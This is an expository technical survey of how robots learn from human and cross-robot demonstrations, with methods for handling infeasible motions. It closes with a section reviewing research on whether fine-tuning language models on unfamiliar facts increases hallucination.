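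A real Franka arm also learned three tasks from an xArm's demonstrations plus ten of its own per task, and succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts. It succeeded in 23 when pretrained on redrawn images, a difference that could be due to chance, and in 11 when trained only on its own demonstrations. The method has not yet been tested on robots that differ more in shape, such as a hand with fingers.

### Whether more data closes the gap

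Another approach is to train a network on so many bodies that it learns the correspondence between them. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A policy trained on the pool often did better on a laboratory's robot than one trained only on that laboratory's recordings.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats people as one more kind of robot. The team filmed people for three to five hours per task and estimated the positions of their hands. They then fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's model $\pi_{0.5}$ on equal parts of this data and robot recordings of a similar task. They did not paint over the hands or train the network to match human and robot images.

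Each test included something that appeared only in the human data. When the robot had to tidy a spice rack in a home it had never seen, human data raised its success rate from 32% to 71%. The success rate for tidying a dresser rose from 25% to 50%, and the score for clearing unfamiliar objects from a table rose from 53% to 63%. In another test, the robot had learned to put eggs into cartons but not to sort them by colour. It placed 57% of the eggs correctly without the human data and 78% with it.

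These gains depended on earlier training with robots. The human videos did not help models pretrained on none or only a quarter of the variety in the robot data. They helped clearly at three quarters, and most when the pretraining also covered other kinds of robot. The network's internal representations of human and robot images were far apart without robot pretraining and overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. Human data was nearly as useful as recordings from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser, but clearly less useful for clearing the table, where it helped about as much as data from a different robot arm.

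In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) reversed the order, pretraining a model on up to 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people, then fine-tuning it on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as using tongs and drawing liquid into a syringe. Each doubling of the video lowered the error in predicting human hand motion by about 0.002. The robot's average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, without levelling off.

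Retargeting was still necessary at this scale. The robot's hands had 22 movable joints, and Zheng and colleagues converted every human hand pose into angles for those joints. A model pretrained only on wrist motion did poorly on all five tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. A model pretrained on fingertip positions was inconsistent, because small errors in those positions could produce impossible hand poses.

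Two comparisons suggest that human video can replace much of the robot data used in pretraining. *HumanScale* (2026) pretrained models on equal hours of human video and robot recordings. With 5,000 hours, the error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.0204 after human video and 0.0254 after robot recordings. A hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 demonstrations, compared with 8,000 for robot recordings, and the human demonstrations were more varied. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also found that human video led to higher task success from 500 to 5,000 hours, but at 100 hours robot data was slightly better in two of three test settings.

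Nearly all these systems still needed data from the robot they were to control:

| System | Demonstrations from another body | Data from the robot itself |
|---|---|---|
| EasyMimic | 100 human videos per task | Up to 20 recordings per task |
| HumanEgo | 30 minutes of human video | None |
| Demo-JEPA, real robot | Videos of a UR5e arm | 3,903 recordings over 19 tasks |
| UniLatent, real robot | 61 to 150 xArm recordings per task | 10 recordings per task |
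| Kareer and colleagues | 3 to 5 hours of human video per task | An equal share of recordings from a similar task, after large-scale robot pretraining |
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours of human video, plus 50 hours filmed to match the robot's view | 4 hours, plus 20 to 100 recordings per task |

EgoScale's robot could also learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones (per object, in the case of bottles). It scored 0.88 out of 1 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing bottles. This worked only after both the large-scale pretraining and the four hours of robot data. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), an earlier project called DexWild found that performance fell when the ratio of human to robot data became too high.

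In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a movement models predict better when trained on more human video. They trained a vision-language-action model and a second model that also predicts future video. For both, they kept the robot data fixed at about 353 hours and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. On recordings of a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting where the wrist moves fell by 20.2% in the first model and 18.8% in the second. Errors in predicting how the wrist turns and where the fingertips go did not fall consistently. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% in the first model and from 39.6% to 45.4% in the second. With 240 attempts per model, either gain could be due to chance, though both models improved.

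The gains may be smaller than EgoScale's because the models trained on much less human video and had already trained on hundreds of hours of robot data. Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the fingers did not benefit. First, estimates of hand pose from video contain errors, which matter little when the wrist moves 30 cm but can hide a small turn of a fingertip. Second, contact depends on the body. A slight shift changes which part of the finger touches the object, and the correction that keeps a human grip steady may be wrong for a robot's hand.

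## Selecting the human motions that a robot can perform

A demonstration is feasible for a robot if the robot's body can carry it out. Retargeting can convert a person's motion into gripper commands without error and still produce something the robot cannot do. *X-DIFFUSION* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving a plate. A person slides her fingers under the rim and lifts. A gripper with two flat jaws can't easily do that, and would more reliably push the plate across the table.

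Human demonstrations may not help a robot learn if they include motions it cannot perform. For each of five tasks, Pace and colleagues recorded 5 demonstrations on a robot arm and 100 by people. Two earlier methods that use human demonstrations without selecting them did little or no better than a policy trained on the 5 robot recordings alone, and a third such method did worse. These methods also differed in what input the policy received, so the human data may not be the only cause. But the human data seems to have contributed, because the robot tried to grasp pans and plates from the side, as several of the people had done, although the arm could only grasp them from above.

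### Using infeasible motions as a rough guide

X-Diffusion keeps all the human demonstrations but limits what the robot learns from each one. It builds on diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. During training, the program takes a recorded action sequence $A_0$, picks a noise level $k$ and adds noise:

$$A_k = A_0 + \sigma_k Z$$

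Here $Z$ is a set of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_k$ grows with $k$. (X-Diffusion also shrinks $A_0$ as the noise grows, which doesn't affect the argument.) A network learns to recover $A_0$ from $A_k$, the noise level and the current situation. To act, the robot starts at the highest noise level and works down to zero.

Noise hides small differences between motions before it hides large ones. Suppose that at the moment of grasping, a person's fingertips are 1 cm lower than the robot's jaws would be. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the best possible guess about whether a recorded position is the person's or the robot's will be right 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, the guess will be right only 54% of the time. But if a plate and a pan are 30 cm apart, it is still almost certain which one the hand was reaching for, even with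 5 cm of noise. Longer-lasting differences are also easier to detect, because noise partly averages out. If the fingertips stayed 1 cm lower for 25 recorded positions, the guess would be right 69% of the time with the same 5 cm of noise.

A diffusion policy therefore settles the broad plan at high noise and the exact movement at low noise. X-Diffusion takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. Retargeting puts the human and robot actions into the same form.
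2. A classifier trains on noised actions from both, drawn equally often. It receives the noise level, the noised actions and the situation, and outputs the probability that the actions came from the robot.
3. For each human action sequence, the program finds the lowest noise level at which the classifier gives the robot a probability of at least 50%. This is the minimum indistinguishability step, $k^*$.
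4. The policy trains on robot actions at every noise level, and on each human action only at levels from its own $k^*$ upwards.

If $\ell_k(A)$ is the error in recovering the action sequence $A$ at noise level $k$, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[\ell_k(A)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{k \ge k^*(A)\}\,\ell_k(A)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 100 noise levels. A person who grasps a pan from above moves much as the robot would, so $k^*$ might be 11, and the policy would train on that grasp at 90 of the levels. For a grasp from the side, $k^*$ might be 61, which leaves 40 levels. Both grasps help the policy learn to reach for the pan and carry it to the plate. At low noise, where the policy learns how to close the jaws, only the robot recordings and the robot-like human grasps remain.

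The classifier measures how closely a motion resembles the robot recordings, which is not quite the same as whether the robot can perform it. With only five recordings per task, the classifier may label a motion the robot could easily make as human because none of the recordings includes it.

X-Diffusion had the highest success rate on all five tasks, and its average was 16% above the alternatives. The robot attempted each task 10 times with each method, which is too few to measure success on a single task precisely, since 7 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Over all 50 attempts, a gap of 16 percentage points would be something like 38 successes against 30, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in ten. The consistency across tasks is better evidence, because a method would beat an equally good rival on all five only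 about once in 32 times. The trials therefore support the claim that X-Diffusion is better, but they don't establish precisely how much better, or how much a second round of training would change the results.

Pace and colleagues also compared X-Diffusion with filtering by hand. They replayed every human demonstration on the robot and discarded those that failed, about half. With the same network, training on the remaining half gave better results than training on everything, which is the clearest evidence that the infeasible demonstrations did harm. X-Diffusion outperformed this filtered training on every task, so the discarded half apparently contained something useful. The policy could use more of the human data for hanging a mug on a rack than for standing a bottle upright, and it gained more from the data on the mug task.

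Larger experiments support the same idea for other kinds of flawed data. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a few good demonstrations and many flawed ones. In a maze and in motion planning for a robot arm, the flawed demonstrations reached the goal but were jerky, so the policy used them only at high noise. In a block-sorting task, the flawed demonstrations showed competent grasping, but every block went into the wrong bin, so the policy used them only at low noise. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 1,000 trials each for the first two tasks and about 800 blocks for the third. Jerkiness is the average squared acceleration.

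| Training data | Maze, success | Maze, jerkiness | Arm, success | Arm, jerkiness | Block sorting, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations only | 57.5 | 31.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 | 61.0 |
| All, at every noise level | 99.4 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 42.7 | 22.7 |
| All, flawed ones at selected levels | 99.5 | 31.0 | 65.9 | 31.4 | 93.3 |

In another maze test, the policy trained only on jerky demonstrations at high noise and only on smooth ones at low noise. It still succeeded 99.0% of the time and moved smoothly, so the plan and the fine movement come from different noise levels.

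The block-sorting result also points to a limit of X-Diffusion, which uses human data only at high noise. This works well when the robot can follow the person's plan but can't copy their exact hand movements. If the robot can't follow the plan, for example because it takes two hands, the difference will remain even after a lot of noise is added, so $k^*$ will be high and the policy will learn almost nothing from the demonstration.

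### Judging feasibility by trying

X-Diffusion needs robot recordings for comparison. Without them, the robot can try to follow each demonstration and measure how close it gets. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* to reuse recordings from a robot arm with seven working joints on an arm with three. The task was to put a book in an empty part of a shelf. Some recordings moved the book over the books already there, which the simpler arm could also do. Others moved it around those books, and the simpler arm might knock them over if it tried to follow.

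Their method first uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that follows the recorded states as closely as the learner's body allows. Each demonstration $\xi$ then gets a weight

$$w(\xi) = \exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma^t d(s_t, s_t^d) - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d(s_t, s_t^d)$ is the distance between the learner's state and the demonstrator's at step $t$. The discount $\gamma$ is below 1 and reduces the influence of later steps, since an early deviation tends to cause later ones. $C$ is usually set so that the most feasible demonstration gets a weight of 1, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls. If the best demonstration has a total distance of 0 and $\sigma = 1$, a demonstration with a distance of 2 gets a weight of 0.14, and one with a distance of 5 gets 0.007. Imitation then samples demonstrations in proportion to their weights.

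Cao and colleagues chose gradual weights because a yes-or-no filter discards whatever is useful in a demonstration that is only slightly infeasible. In four simulated walking and swimming tasks, their method had the highest average return, though in two of them its lead over an earlier feasibility score could easily be due to chance. Adding demonstrations from very different bodies lowered the return of every method, including theirs. The weight applies to a whole demonstration, so one impossible moment lowers the weight of everything else in it, whereas X-Diffusion judges each short sequence of actions separately.

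These weights are fixed before imitation begins. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, by Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), instead updates its weights as the robot learns. The method, EF-GAIfO, extends a form of imitation that needs only the demonstrator's states. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's movements from the robot's, and the robot earns more reward when its movements look more like the demonstrator's. In the ordinary version, a movement the robot cannot perform counts as much as any other, so the robot earns reward for attempting it.

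EF-GAIfO adds a second network, which learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's own movements. It reconstructs familiar movements well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error $e$ on a demonstrated movement indicates how far that movement is from anything the robot has done. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - e}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}}$$

limited to values from 0 to 1. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.75. The discriminator multiplies each demonstrated movement's part of its loss by this weight. Each round of training then goes as follows:

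1. The robot acts, and reinforcement learning improves its policy.
2. The reconstruction network trains on the robot's new movements.
3. The program recalculates the weights of the demonstrated movements.
4. The discriminator trains on the weighted demonstrations and the robot's movements.

As the robot's repertoire grows, more of the demonstrations resemble motions it has already made, and they gain weight. In a simple test, a simulated point was shown a path at two speeds, one of them above the point's speed limit. After 100 rounds, the average weight was 0.14 for the slow demonstrations and 0.02 for the fast ones. After 3,000 rounds, the averages were 0.92 and 0.14. The program also loosens the thresholds during training, so part of the increase comes from that change rather than from the robot's experience.

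In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. Takebayashi and colleagues recorded 30 human demonstrations with a hand-held device, deliberately including fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might be unable to copy. The table gives success rates in per cent for EF-GAIfO, the ordinary version, and a version whose weights come from a method designed to detect poor demonstrations instead of infeasible ones.

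| Task | EF-GAIfO | Weights for quality | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, two speeds | 90 | 20 | 15 |
| Moving point, five paths | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Simulated quadruped, random object position | 86 | 26 | 35 |
| Real quadruped, random object position | 80 | 30 | 20 |

Over the four settings, the real robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts with EF-GAIfO and in 6 of 40 with each of the other methods. It made only 10 attempts per setting, but the gap here is large enough that this matters little. With the weights for quality, the simulated robot typically tilted so far that the gripper hit the ground and could not close. The robot had a walking controller from the start and learned only which speeds, turns, tilts and gripper commands to give it.

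EF-GAIfO evaluates a movement based only on the robot's body, not its surroundings, even though a robot can step up only if there is something to step on. *EGM*, a 2025 paper on humanoid robots, describes this problem in motion-capture data, which includes people climbing stairs and sitting on chairs but not the stairs or chairs themselves.

### Removing impossible motions for humanoids

Humanoid robots often learn from large collections of human motion capture. In simulation, the robot tries to follow each recorded motion and earns reward for staying close to it. The robot cannot perform some of these motions, such as cartwheels or steps wider than its legs are long.

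He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, automated the removal of motions the robot could not perform. They began with 13,000 sequences. After retargeting and filtering by simple rules, such as excluding sitting on the ground, about 10,000 remained. They then trained an imitator in simulation on all of these. It had exact information about every part of the robot's body, which a real robot would lack, and it was trained without the random disturbances that prepare a policy for the real world. They reasoned that if even this imitator could not follow a motion, the motion was probably impossible for the robot. About 8,500 sequences passed.

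A policy meant for the real robot then trained on these sequences. It followed 72.5% of all 10,000 sequences to the end, compared with 67.9% for a policy trained on all 10,000. The researchers suggest that training on motions the policy can never perform is wasted effort. But the number of motions mattered more than the filter did, since success fell to 61.3% when a policy trained on a random tenth of the 8,500 sequences.

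A motion that the imitator fails to perform may still be possible for the robot. The imitator trained on the unfiltered collection, so the impossible motions may have kept it from learning some of the possible ones.

### How much to remove

Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ExBody2*, varied the strictness of such a filter. They trained a policy on a whole collection, ranked the motions by how badly its legs followed them, and continued training on the motions that passed each of five cut-offs. They ignored errors in the arms to keep a wide range of gestures. They then tested every policy on the whole collection. The strictest cut-off left mostly simple, static motions, and the policy trained on them performed poorly on the rest. The loosest kept too many unstable motions. The second loosest worked best. With filtering, the average error in the joint angles fell from 0.136 to 0.108 radians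 in simulation, and by about as much on a real robot, although in simulation the robot matched the demonstrated speed slightly less well.

Even among motions a robot can perform, the easiest are not the most useful. In *LIMMT*, Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026) replayed motions in a simulator, ranked them by physical faults such as sliding feet or a floating body, and trained a separate policy on each tenth of the ranking. The tenth with the fewest faults gave a success rate of 94.6%, and the tenth with the most gave 92.2%. The best result, 96.3%, came from motions between the 60th and 70th percentiles, in the worse half of the ranking. Removing motions with a lot of floating improved the policy, but removing the fastest motions made it worse, even though excessive joint speed is one sign that a robot can't follow a motion.

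Guan and colleagues also found that removing badly faulty motions raised success from 94.2% to 95.4%. They found that a small collection can be enough if it is varied. Choosing 3% of the data, favoring motions that were energetic and unlike one another, gave 95.6% success, while a random 3% gave 83.8%.

When a robot fails to follow a motion, the motion may be impossible and should be removed from training, or the robot may just need more practice. He, Luo and colleagues gave their imitator extra practice on the motions it failed at before removing them. *BeyondMimic* (2025) keeps every motion and has the robot practise the parts it fails at most often. That makes sense if every motion is feasible, but a robot that keeps returning to an impossible one will waste training time. *PhyGile* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its training unlocks motions level by level, from easy to hard, and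 a separate level holds those that are impossible in the simulator, such as swimming and flying. Someone still has to decide which motions belong in that level. EF-GAIfO avoids a permanent decision by reconsidering every motion in each round, but a feasible motion unlike anything the robot has tried will get little weight until the robot happens to do something close to it.

Filtering may matter less with more data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniWAM*, trained models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with and without a similar amount of human video. The human video lowered performance with small amounts of data and began to help at about 1,000 hours. With roughly 5,000 hours of each, it raised success on simulated tasks in altered surroundings from 62.8% to 67.6%. However, the human video never trained the part of the model that outputs the robot's movements, so the robot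 could not directly copy infeasible human movements. Kareer and colleagues trained their model to predict human hand motion without a feasibility filter, and the human data helped once the model had trained on enough kinds of robot data. X-Diffusion used only five robot recordings per task, so each infeasible demonstration had far more influence.

Researchers can also repair a motion that the robot cannot perform. *OmniTrack* (2026) reports that policies trained on retargeted human motions got worse as the collection grew, and that first converting the motions into physically possible ones made training stable. *Imitating What Works* (2026) keeps the object's path but discards the person's grip. A simulated robot tries to move the object along that path using its own grasps, and the policy learns from the successful attempts. In the plate example, the robot would copy the plate's path but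 find its own way to hold it.

The demonstrator can also avoid the problem if she knows the robot's limits while she is moving. *FeasibleCap* (2026) describes a system that warns her when she exceeds them. Without warnings, 83% of the frames in pick-and-place demonstrations broke at least one limit on the robot's motion. When the robot replayed demonstrations of tossing an object, it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts with those recorded without warnings and in 6 of 10 with those recorded with warnings. Most of the remaining violations occurred at release, when a throw needs the most speed.

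## Fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know

A language model can write any answer that a person can, but it may lack the knowledge behind the answer. Annotators, the people who write training answers, seldom know which facts a model learned in pre-training, so some of their answers state facts that are new to it. Several researchers have suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up, even when all the answers are true.

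### The conjecture

The best-known version comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who presented it in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. The talk is also available as the Berkeley Talks podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described a pre-trained model as containing a network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that produces answers from those facts. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns to state what it knows. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the pre-training text never mentioned the film, the model learns to give a title without knowing it.

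Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they know fewer facts than ChatGPT. A model can learn how to express uncertainty from the answers it is trained on, but Schulman thought it couldn't learn when to do so from them. He recommended reinforcement learning to teach that.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in writing the same month, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. If the model knows the answer to a training question, fine-tuning strengthens the link between question and answer, as intended. If it doesn't, the model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, and learn to produce answers it has no basis for. Unknown facts therefore do more harm when the training generalises better. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must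 answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarising a document or writing a story. Leo Gao had argued in 2021 that behaviour cloning makes models miscalibrated, for much the same reason.

Readers of Goldberg's notes raised two good objections. One was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it might add the new fact as pre-training does, and nobody thinks pre-training on new facts teaches a model to lie. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that the comparison with reinforcement learning held only for the largest model.

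### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Testing the conjecture requires knowing which facts are new to a particular model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised a method for this called SliCK, which later experiments have reused. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pre-trained. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?", based on facts from the database Wikidata.

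They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took the most probable next token, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

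| Category | Most probable answer is right | Sampled answers are right | Example | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | In all ten prompts | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? | 19,528 |
| Maybe known | In some prompts | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 20,674 |
| Weakly known | Never | At least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 13,825 |
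| Unknown | Never | Never | Where is Benedict located? | 27,673 |

The last category seems accurate. When Gekhman and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on each category separately, it never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

For the main experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions at a time and varied the share of unknown ones from none to all, while keeping the mix of question types the same. Each run lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model reproduced every training answer. They also tested the model at the epoch where its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Stopping training at this point is called early stopping.

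The test questions had no people, places or answers in common with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. A model that does worse on them is getting questions wrong that it could previously answer. Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean these errors, whereas the conjecture also covers inventing answers to questions the model could never have answered.

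### What unknown facts do to known ones

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping it had learned most of the known training answers but only a small part of the unknown ones. With longer training it learned the rest, and its test accuracy fell. When half of the training questions were unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. (These figures look low because about a third of the test questions were themselves unknown to the model.)

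A larger share of unknown questions also means fewer known ones, which could lower accuracy by itself. Gekhman and colleagues therefore repeated each run with the unknown questions deleted and not replaced. Deleting them made almost no difference to accuracy at early stopping. After 50 epochs, the model trained without them was clearly more accurate. It had lost very little accuracy since early stopping, so the harm from long training came mainly from the unknown questions.

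They then fitted a straight-line relationship to the results from all epochs and all mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training questions that the model has learned to answer, and $|D|$ is the total number of training questions. For the training set that is half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known answers and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The predicted drop of 4.2 points matches the measured one, though the measured accuracies are about 2.4 points higher. Overall, the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

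The harm spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had held out seven relations, such as who founded or owns something. Accuracy on these also rose as the model learned known facts and fell as it learned unknown ones, with coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. Learning where an unfamiliar town is can therefore make a model worse at naming the founder of a familiar company. Accuracy fell by at most about 6 points on the held-out relations, compared with 14 on the relations used in training.

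They also trained one model on each category alone, and one on the natural mixture, to see which facts are best to train on. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training questions | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, early stopping | Highly known, 50 epochs | Maybe known, early stopping | Maybe known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
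| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions that PaLM 2-S had answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. Even with early stopping, its overall accuracy was 6 points lower than that of the model trained on the natural mixture, though this gap may exist only because training on unknown facts gives a model no practice at retrieving what it knows.

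The best facts to train on were those the model knew with moderate certainty, or "maybe-known" facts. Compared with training on highly known facts, training on them raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts by almost 10 points and barely lowered it on highly known ones. Perhaps a model trained only on questions it would always get right has little practice with harder ones.

When Gekhman and colleagues updated all the model's weights, the model eventually learned the new facts but got worse at recalling old ones. This answers the objection that fine-tuning might simply add the new fact. The InstructGPT finding is easier to reconcile with these results, because fine-tuning on known facts improved accuracy. A data set with enough known facts could therefore reduce errors overall, especially if training stops early.

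The experiment gives less evidence about whether a model becomes more likely to answer when it should not, because almost all the models had to answer every question. In one exception, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half unknown and replaced each unknown answer with "I don't know". At early stopping, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all questions answered correctly and 22% answered wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model that always answered. After 50 epochs its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, so longer training did not reduce accuracy as it had without the "I don't know" answers.

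### What the wrong answers look like

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the other kind of error, made-up answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge. Their hypothesis follows from the training loss. When a model can't tell from an unfamiliar question what the answer should be, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

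$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{unf}}} -\log P(y)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples. The question $x$ does not appear inside the sum, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. The solution is the frequency of each answer in $D_{\text{unf}}$. This is the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues again, with all the unfamiliar questions in a single group that the learner cannot tell apart.

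They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the other, the right answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Guessing evenly between B and C gives a loss of 0.69 on each of those unfamiliar questions, compared with 1.39 for guessing evenly among all four letters. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards an even split between B and C.

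Another version of the experiment used trivia questions that need a short written answer. When the training set gave the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to the unfamiliar training questions, the model instead wrote "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third training set contained just as many "I don't know" answers but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on it abstained about equally often however familiar the question was. To teach a model to admit ignorance, the "I don't know" examples therefore have to be on questions that the model itself can't answer, and an annotator usually doesn't know which those are.

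This is closer to what Schulman and Goldberg had in mind than a fall in accuracy on known facts. It also fits "Frequency Shock", a pattern of wrong answers described earlier in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023). A fine-tuned model gives rare names too often if they were in its training answers, and common names too seldom if they were not.

Kang and colleagues then tested Schulman's remedy. They trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and abstained when it was 0. This is expected, since a random guess among four letters earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. So reinforcement learning can teach a model when to abstain if the reward for abstaining is higher than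 the average reward for guessing.

For longer texts, the reward usually comes from a second model that rates the answers, and this reward model can lack knowledge too. If its training data include high ratings for claims it cannot check, it learns to rate unfamiliar claims highly. Kang and colleagues found this when they trained a reward model on texts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained another on texts by Llama 2 7B, the same model it was based on. Claims that are unfamiliar to this reward model are also unfamiliar to the model that wrote them, so the unfamiliar claims in its training data are mostly false and have low ratings.

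| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The last method mostly removed false claims without reducing the number of true ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog that lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the last method wrote only that the show was a series of short films with puppets.

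### Facts the model has seen but barely knows

Schulman's example was a film the model had never read about. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning can cause problems even with facts the model has already seen. They first trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which occurred much more often than others. The model could recall all of them in the form it had read them. They then taught it to answer questions, using either the most common facts or the rarest. Training on the common facts gave about 10% higher accuracy on other facts. The difference shrank when they pre-trained the model for longer, so that it saw even rare facts many times.

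In an experiment with real facts, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answer was the USA, soccer or actor. They split these questions into two training sets by how popular the subject was on Wikipedia. For example, one set included a question about which country Chrysler is in, and the other included the same question about the far more obscure Robinson. The answers and the types of question were the same in both sets. The researchers then tested the models only on questions with other answers, so that always replying "actor" would not help. The model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects 37.4%. A model without fine-tuning scored 20.1%, so training on obscure facts still helped overall, though less.

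On history questions from MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the questions that were easiest for it, 55.6% after training on the other half, and 58.8% after training on all of them. Adding the harder half to the easier half doubled the data but lowered the score.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this as competition between memory and a shortcut. When a question asks for Edwin Wallock's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about Wallock, or it can use only the word "occupation" and name a common one. They analysed the choice in a very small neural network that divides its attention between the subject's name and the type of question. Each fact has a salience $S$, which measures how strongly the network links the name to the right answer. The network gives a wrong answer when its attention to the name falls to

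$$\text{attention to the name} \le \frac{d}{S}$$

for some constant $d$. If $d$ is 1, a fact with a salience of 10 survives until attention falls to 0.1, while a fact with a salience of 2 is lost at 0.5. Each training step moves attention towards whichever part of the question did more to predict the answer. For a famous person that is the name. For an obscure person it is the word "occupation", and the shift affects every other question about occupations. The stored facts stay in the network, but it stops using the weaker ones.

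Two results from the full-sized models fit this account. The Llama model trained on popular subjects paid more attention to the names in test questions. Models trained on the two sets also did equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but a gap opened and widened as less popular questions were added. So training a model on facts about famous people may improve its answers about obscure people more than training it on facts about obscure people.

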